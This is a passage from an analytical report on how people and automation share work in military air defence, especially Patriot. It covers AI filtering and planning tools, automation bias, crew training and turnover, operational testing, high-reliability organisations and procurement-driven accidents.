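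Hawley thought there were few firm rules for dividing work between people and automation. Designers usually have to build a prototype, try it with experts, change it and try again. He complained that US defence programmes leave most evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is little time or money for a redesign. An adaptive system needs more trials than a fixed one, because each division of labour and each switch between them has to work.

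### AI that filters and recommends

Some company commanders in the Network Integration Evaluations used their second-in-command, the executive officer, as a "Digital XO" who watched the screens and passed on what mattered. Several liked the arrangement because it freed them to command. Hawley and Swehla noted that nobody had rigorously evaluated it, and that it probably created extra coordination, since the commander has to explain what he needs and the executive officer has to keep up as those needs change.

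AI could do the same job without taking up an officer. The battle captain described earlier receives 60 messages an hour and can dismiss 54 of them. If a filter hid 50 of those 54, it would save her about 21 minutes an hour, including the time she needs to return to her own task after each one. If it also hid one in 20 of the relevant messages, then over a 12-hour shift it would hide about 600 irrelevant messages and three or four that she needed.

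The operator cannot tell which hidden messages matter without reading them. Reading them all in batches, at 10 seconds each, would take about 100 of the 250 minutes that the filter saves in a shift. She would still save about 150 minutes, but a warning about an enemy column might be an hour old when she found it. A filter that ranks messages but leaves them all visible has a milder version of this problem, because a busy operator may never reach the bottom of the list.

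Recommendations are easier to check because the operator can see them. The US Air Force has been testing AI tools that propose courses of action to battle managers. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described an experiment in which the software produced 10 courses of action in about 10 seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that the software's plans were not necessarily all viable.

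By those figures, an officer would have to check the 10 plans in an average of roughly a minute and a half each to finish sooner than the people did. That may be enough time to spot an aircraft without the range to reach its target. It is less likely to be enough to check whether a tanker, a jamming aircraft and a strike can all be in the right place at the same time. The officer does get a wider choice, which may be worth the time, but the one second it takes to generate a plan has almost no bearing on how long it takes to use one.

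The Air Force later reported better results from the same series of experiments. The best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people working without AI, who took about 19 minutes. This is strong evidence that such tools can produce good plans quickly. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it compares the best machine results with those of people in general. The figures also come from the service developing the tools, and experts judging a plan in an experiment have more time than a battle manager would.

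More accurate tools should reduce the work. If an officer needs 10 minutes to make a plan unaided and one minute to check the software's, and has to start again whenever the software's plan is bad, the average time is 3 minutes when one plan in five is bad and 1.5 minutes when one in 20 is. In general, the tool saves time if

checking time < (1 − share of plans rejected) × time to do the work unaided

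But the formula assumes that the officer catches the bad plans. If she becomes less watchful as the tool improves, the tool can save a great deal of time and still let more bad plans through. Suppose one plan in five is bad and the officer, expecting trouble, catches nine in ten of the bad ones. The bad plans she misses are then 2 per cent of all plans. If the tool improves until only one plan in 20 is bad, but she relaxes and catches only half of those, the figure rises to 2.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but automation bias makes the pattern plausible.

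Designers could do some of the checking. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It recommends certifying systems before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system is likely to fail. An officer who knew that a planning tool was weak on refuelling could check that part of a plan first and spend less time on the rest.

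Certification would be useful, although ARI goes too far in writing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, because the Army added Weapon Safe to Patriot about 20 years after fielding the system. The results of certification would also have to reach the people at the consoles, which the early test findings about Patriot's track classification did not. Certification would soon be out of date for an AI agent that can gain new tools after its assessment, a problem that Richard and colleagues identified in their review of agent testing.

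Whether AI removes work depends largely on whether a person can check its output with less effort than it would take to produce it. A suggested route is easy to check against a map. A summary of 600 messages is hard to check without reading the messages, and a threat label may be impossible to check in 10 seconds from a screen that shows only the label. Links from each claim to the original report would make checking faster, unless the original came from a source the software had already misread. When the Department of War announced Agent Network, it promised commanders options within seconds but gave no figure for how long they would need to check them.

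## Training, staffing and organisation

An officer can check a machine's plan quickly only if she already has a good idea of what a bad plan looks like. Patriot crews needed similar knowledge to question the system's labels, but few had it. The Army had trained them for a different kind of task and soon moved them to other posts, and its tests did little to show how much this mattered.

### Drills and expertise

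A drill teaches a crew to do a known task in a fixed order. It suits jobs such as setting up a launcher, where a slow crew can improve by repeating the same steps. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the last one revealed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) pointed out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that there may also be several ways to reach the right decision. One crew might query a transponder first and another might call the battalion, and an evaluator using a checklist could mark either crew wrong.

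The Army nevertheless taught both jobs in much the same way. The board that investigated the 2003 shoot-downs criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment", as quoted in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007). The Army's description of the air battle task had 10 steps and 109 sub-steps, according to *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012). A trainee could meet the standard for each task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle, as Hawley and colleagues put it.

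They defined expertise as consistently superior performance on the tasks that represent a field, and drew on Donald Norman's account of how people acquire it. A learner first gathers facts, such as the speeds at which the software labels a track a missile. Practice turns these facts into a skill that works under pressure. Finally, the learner reorganises this knowledge through reflection, and may come to see the label as one possible explanation of the radar's data.

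Brooks and colleagues described an experiment with 28 Patriot crews that shows why the difference between drills and expertise matters. Crews that had spent more hours working together performed better in the simulator, but only on tasks they routinely trained for. They had no advantage when information about an unknown aircraft conflicted. Extra training in communication did not help either. The researchers had not assigned crews their hours together, so better crews may have stayed together longer, but such crews should also have done better when the information conflicted.

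Crews still need drills, because a crew with 10 seconds to act must carry out the routine steps without thinking about them. Hawley and colleagues regarded routine skill as the foundation for handling surprises. But a crew who know only the routine may follow the software when something unusual happens. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can together make a system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

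### What deliberate practice requires

Deliberate practice is a long period of active learning in which people work on their weaknesses under an instructor. For example, an instructor might show a crew a track labelled "anti-radiation missile" that is really a friendly jet. If the crew fire, the instructor stops the exercise, asks what each of them looked at, and points out that the object had levelled off instead of diving at the radar. The crew then practise on similar tracks until they notice such clues in time.

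Some of those tracks have to be real missiles. If every suspicious label in training turned out to be wrong, the crew would learn to ignore labels, which could get them killed. Hawley and colleagues wanted operators to learn when the software is reliable, and cited research suggesting that people can cope with imperfect automation if they know how it goes wrong. Instructors need honest test results to teach this.

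They also need plenty of scenarios, because trainees start to recognise one after about three uses. At that rate, a crew training twice a week would need about 35 new scenarios a year. Patriot's built-in trainer came with only a few. According to Brooks and colleagues, it also gave no automatic feedback and did not let instructors freeze or replay an exercise. Much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues observed was what they called free play, in which crews worked through a scenario without close supervision.

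Feedback has to explain why a decision was right or wrong. If a crew hold fire on a friendly jet because they were slow to notice it, they have made the right decision by luck, but they would still receive credit under a simple scoring system.

How long it takes to become an expert is uncertain. Norman put the minimum for an entry-level expert at 5,000 hours of practice, and the psychologists Ericsson and Charness estimated 10,000. Hawley and colleagues equated 5,000 hours with two years of full-time effort, or 48 hours every week without a holiday. At 10 hours a week, it would take nearly ten years. A 2014 analysis of many studies by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald also gives reason for caution, because it found that deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games but less than 1 per cent in professions.

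Comparable jobs may be a better guide than a universal number of hours. Hawley and colleagues collected these times for people starting without specific training:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer, who runs a battery's air battle | 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
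| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28–40 months |

The US Patriot times were estimates of how quickly someone could qualify. The assistant's time included a 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance. The Israeli and air traffic control times included long periods of supervised work. Israel also removed operators from alert duty if they failed an exam.

Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the longer programmes were the right solution, and the comparison does not show that Israeli crews judged tracks better. Israel also chose its officer candidates from its best sergeants, and selection may matter as much as training. A 1992 RAND study, described by Brooks and colleagues, tested nearly all the Army's enlisted Patriot operators in simulated battles. Scoring one category higher on the military's aptitude test helped at least as much as an extra year of experience.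 This may mean that aptitude is very important, or that a year of familiar scenarios taught operators very little.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### The Patriot training demonstration

After its review of the shoot-downs, the Army Research Laboratory team spent five years helping the air defence branch act on the findings. One problem was a gap in the middle of the training sequence. The Army had a facility where a Patriot crew could train with every part of the network involved in an engagement, but the facility's staff told the researchers that crews often needed extensive remedial training before they could use it.

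The team and the Air Defense School therefore built a demonstration of training for expertise. It followed the deliberate practice model and used simulators, prototype lessons and instructors who were experienced operators. The participants came from an operational Patriot unit. The project aimed to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it.

Hawley reported positive results on all three in Armed Forces Journal. He gave no scores or number of participants, and did not compare the participants with crews who had trained in the usual way. His account is reasonable evidence that an ordinary unit could take part in such training and would accept it, but weak evidence of how much the training improved judgement, especially since the team that reported the results had helped design it.

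Army units became able to acquire stand-alone simulators to supplement the trainer built into Patriot, but the Army did little to reorganise training around deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Unlike the one-time purchase of a simulator, deliberate practice takes up the time of expert instructors every year, and they are the people a busy unit most wants on duty. Without them, a better simulator may only provide more free play.

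The Army later returned to the problem. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) found in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* that research on Patriot still pointed to weak expertise, fading skills and poor crew coordination. They recommended that the Army study what experts know and how teams work together, in addition to breaking the job into tasks. The Air Defense School agreed to try this on Patriot's air battle training.

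*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) described a new tool for teaching firing decisions. By 2022 the U.S. Army also had a course called Patriot Top Gun, meant to produce "adaptive officers". According to the Army's *Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022), the course ended with each student presenting an air defence plan to a panel of experts. The presentation is a demanding test of planning, but it does not show whether an officer would doubt a false track in time.

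### Postings that end too soon

Training does little for a unit if the people trained soon leave. Hawley's team found Patriot units "very turbulent places". Two wars and routine transfers caused some of this turbulence, but the Army's personnel system caused a considerable share by making it hard to keep people in one job long enough to become good at it.

Suppose operators need 24 months to become expert and each posting lasts 36 months. With arrivals spread evenly, only a third of the posts will have an expert in them at any time. In general, the share is

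share of experts = 1 − (time to become expert / length of posting)

If a control station needs two people and the Army assigns them at random, both will be experts only 11 per cent of the time. Extending the posting to 60 months raises the share of experts to 60 per cent and the share of expert pairs to 36 per cent. Shortening the training course would also raise these figures, but only by lowering the standard for an expert.

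Turnover also breaks up teams. If two people each serve 36 months and arrive at different times, their pairing lasts 18 months on average. This harms even routine work, since the 28 crews did better on familiar tasks the longer they had worked together. A commander can reduce the harm by planning who works with whom, and can avoid pairing two beginners, but cannot create experience the unit lacks.

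One possible solution is to follow Army aviation, where warrant officers remain expert pilots throughout their careers while commissioned officers move on to staff jobs and commands. Hawley and colleagues argued that supervising an air battle was at least as demanding as flying and deserved a similar career path. But a separate path takes people away from other jobs, and the Army would have to offer enough pay and promotion to keep them.

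Units can perform well despite high turnover. In a 1987 study of US aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described a very reliable organisation whose crew changed constantly. They thought the turnover might help, because the crew were always teaching newcomers and people brought ideas from other ships. Carrier crews, however, can practise on real aircraft every day they fly. Rotation probably does most harm in units that rarely do the hard part of their job.

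The Army will soon need many more beginners. Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reported plans for four new battalions to relieve what the Army called its "most stressed force element". If a third of existing operators are experts and all the additional ones are beginners, the share of experts will fall to about 27 per cent. The shortage of experts should ease as the beginners learn, and with more battalions to share deployments, each may have more time to train.

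### Testing the crew and the equipment together

Badly prepared crews also make an operational test hard to interpret, as they did with PDB-6, and they may do more than lower the score. They can make the better of two systems look worse, as in this invented example of how often crews identify tracks correctly:

| | Poorly prepared crews | Well-prepared crews |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 70% | 80% |
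| New software | 65% | 95% |

The new software gives crews more information, which experts can use but beginners find confusing. If the Army tested it only with poorly prepared crews, the results would suggest keeping the old version. Tests with experts alone would favour the new one, but the Army would be disappointed if it then gave the software to ordinary units. The Army would need to test both kinds of crew to discover that the software is worth having if crews are trained to use it.

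Armies may be tempted to choose crews for tests who will make the equipment look good. *Pacific Ocean testing of Patriot missile using Fort Bliss ADA Soldiers* (Davis, 2017) describes an operational test in which soldiers intercepted a ballistic missile after 15 months of training and several software updates. Such a test can show what the equipment and a prepared crew can do, but it is a poor guide to how a unit would perform if it had less time to train or had just lost its best operators.

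Testers also have to measure operators' errors directly. In Patriot's PDB-6 test, according to Brooks and colleagues, evaluators relied on users' opinions of how useful the system was. Users can say that a menu is awkward, but they cannot reliably say how often they accepted a wrong label, because they did not know it was wrong. Testers can measure this by planting false tracks and recording what the crew do.

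Hawley wanted the Army to analyse, test and cost the crewed system within its organisation. His team had found that Patriot's problems in managing the air battle came less from individual pieces of equipment than from the lack of a properly working arrangement for using them together. That arrangement included people outside the unit, such as Air Force controllers. A tester who plays a controller and approves every request immediately will miss the delay a crew would face in war.

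The same reasoning applies to cost. Suppose one upgrade costs $30 million and needs no new training, while another costs $20 million but needs $2 million of extra training a year. Over ten years the second costs $40 million, despite its lower purchase price. If the Army never provides the training, performance suffers instead, which is harder to see in a budget.

Hawley's proposal would make tests more expensive, and no test can include every mix of crews, controllers and networks. An army could still check the equipment for faults separately, and test crews, controllers and networks together only in situations where people's judgement matters. Future Combat Systems, an Army programme for a network of vehicles and weapons, came closer than most to planning this way. Brooks and colleagues praised it for making training a key performance requirement from the start and building it into the network.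 The Army cancelled the programme in 2009, so no one found out whether this would produce better crews.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Some organisations do dangerous and complicated work for years with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose work Hawley and colleagues recommended to the air defence branch, studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Their examples include nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier flight decks and air traffic control. An air traffic manager told Hawley's team that 99.9 per cent reliability would not be good enough, because it would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

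According to Weick and Sutcliffe, these organisations treat a near miss as a sign of a problem that could kill people next time. They distrust simple explanations, and their leaders pay attention to what happens on the front line. They expect mistakes and train people to recover from them. In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank.

On USS Gettysburg, these habits might at several points have prevented the shooting. The ship's officers would have treated weeks of trouble with IFF as a danger in itself and made sure every new watch knew about it. When the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, someone would have ordered a ceasefire at once.

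Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Such authority is easier to give when stopping is the safe action. An aircraft waved off a carrier can usually make another approach, but if a junior soldier stops Patriot from firing at a real missile, people on the ground may die.

The theory has a weakness similar to Perrow's. Researchers choose high-reliability organisations for their good records and then describe how they work, without always checking whether less reliable ones have the same habits. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined close calls with US nuclear weapons, which had an excellent public safety record, and concluded that normal accident theory explained these close calls better. The Navy's record is also mixed, since Gettysburg belonged to a carrier's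 strike group.

Air defence units also have little experience to learn from. If one carrier landing in 100 involves a serious mistake, a ship with 100 landings a day will have about one mistake daily. At the same rate, a Patriot force with only 11 engagements, as in the main phase of the 2003 invasion, has a 90 per cent chance of having none. Patriot crews would therefore have to look for near misses in simulated battles and in their daily tracking of friendly aircraft.

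### Who may fire

High-reliability theory is partly an answer to Perrow's dilemma that tight coupling requires central authority while complexity requires judgement on the spot. In air defence, a battery crew and a distant controller each have information that the other needs. The crew are closest to the equipment and may have only seconds to act, but the controller may know that a friendly jet is on its way home.

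In 2003, the Air Force centralised firing authority by requiring Patriot units to get approval before firing, and it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on that luck. Suppose 20 missiles arrive and the software also labels one friendly jet as a missile. Crews who may fire freely engage all 20 missiles but also fire at the jet. If crews need approval from central controllers, the controllers save the jet nine times out of ten, but they approve only 12 of the shots at missiles in time, so eight missiles get through without being fired at. If no missiles arrive, requiring approval lets none through and probably saves the jet. The commander has to choose between the two rules before knowing what the enemy will do.

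A rule that let crews fire freely at ballistic missiles but required approval for all other targets would depend on the system classifying targets correctly. Such a rule might have saved the Tornado, which Patriot mistook for an anti-radiation missile, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot was reporting a ballistic missile when it fired.

High-reliability organisations move authority as conditions change. A headquarters could keep control while many friendly aircraft are flying and hand it to the batteries when satellites detect a missile launch. This would combine some of the benefits of central and local control, but everyone would have to know at all times who held authority. Commanders would also need to trust the crews' judgement, which might be hard to justify when an officer could qualify after about four months of Patriot training and as little as four months on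 the job. Commanders who cannot trust their crews may have to accept the drawbacks of central control.

### Accidents that begin in procurement

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are mostly about organisations that already have the equipment. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argued that the analysis should start earlier, and traced military software accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, which often gives its users little say until the design is almost finished.

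Developers usually follow the "waterfall" model, in which they set the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software in turn. Ding described three ways this leads to accidents. Developers produce confusing controls because they do not watch people using them. They miss dangers that users would have revealed. And when users find a fault in late testing, correcting it may cost too much. Ding cited a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety were made at the concept stage.

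One of Ding's examples is Patriot's failure to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours it had reached a third of a second, enough to make the radar look in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not expected crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. Ding argued that better Army culture or organisation could not have prevented this failure.

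According to GAO's 1992 report on Dhahran, the Army had warned Patriot users that very long running times could cause trouble, but had not said how long was too long. A clear instruction to restart the system every few hours would probably have been enough to prevent the failure. Ding is right that the developers misunderstood how crews used Patriot, but the Army also failed to pass on simple information that crews needed.

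He tested his theory on four cases. Three were accidents: USS Vincennes' shoot-down of the Iranian airliner, the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The fourth was the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which relied partly on software from Kessel Run, an Air Force organisation that works closely with users and updates its products often. He took this case as evidence that such methods can reduce risk.

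The cases can show how an early design decision affects a crew years later. They are much weaker evidence that the waterfall model makes accidents more common. If 90 per cent of military software was developed with that model, three randomly chosen accidents would all involve it 73 per cent of the time, even if the method made no difference. To show a difference, Ding would need accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways. Planning an airlift is also very different from firing a missile, so the success in Kabul may not carry over to air defence.

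The accidents also have other explanations. The Navy first blamed McCain's crew, but its own review acknowledged that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators. The Navy also found that some of the sailors on the bridge were temporarily assigned from a ship with different steering controls and had too little training on McCain's. Better controls or better staffing might have prevented the confusion.

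Ding and Hawley agree on a good deal. Hawley also traced the Patriot crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Ding quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". They differ mainly in emphasis. Ding wants users to influence the software while developers can still change it, whereas Hawley found that even good design changes required more training.

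The US Army has recently drawn on both ideas. In 2025 its 4th Infantry Division began testing a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control, with the developers' engineers working beside the soldiers. At the end of that year the Army also created a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. An engineer in the command post can correct an awkward menu within days, and a specialist officer can tell a commander which of a planning tool's recommendations to doubt. But units will keep losing that knowledge, as Patriot units did, unless these specialists stay for several years.

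Frequent updates also give operators more to learn. If developers release a new version every two weeks and each takes half an hour to learn, an operator will spend 13 hours a year learning them. That is a reasonable use of time if the updates remove dangerous faults. The burden is greater if an update changes what a label means or where a warning appears, because crews will have practised their quickest responses on the old version.
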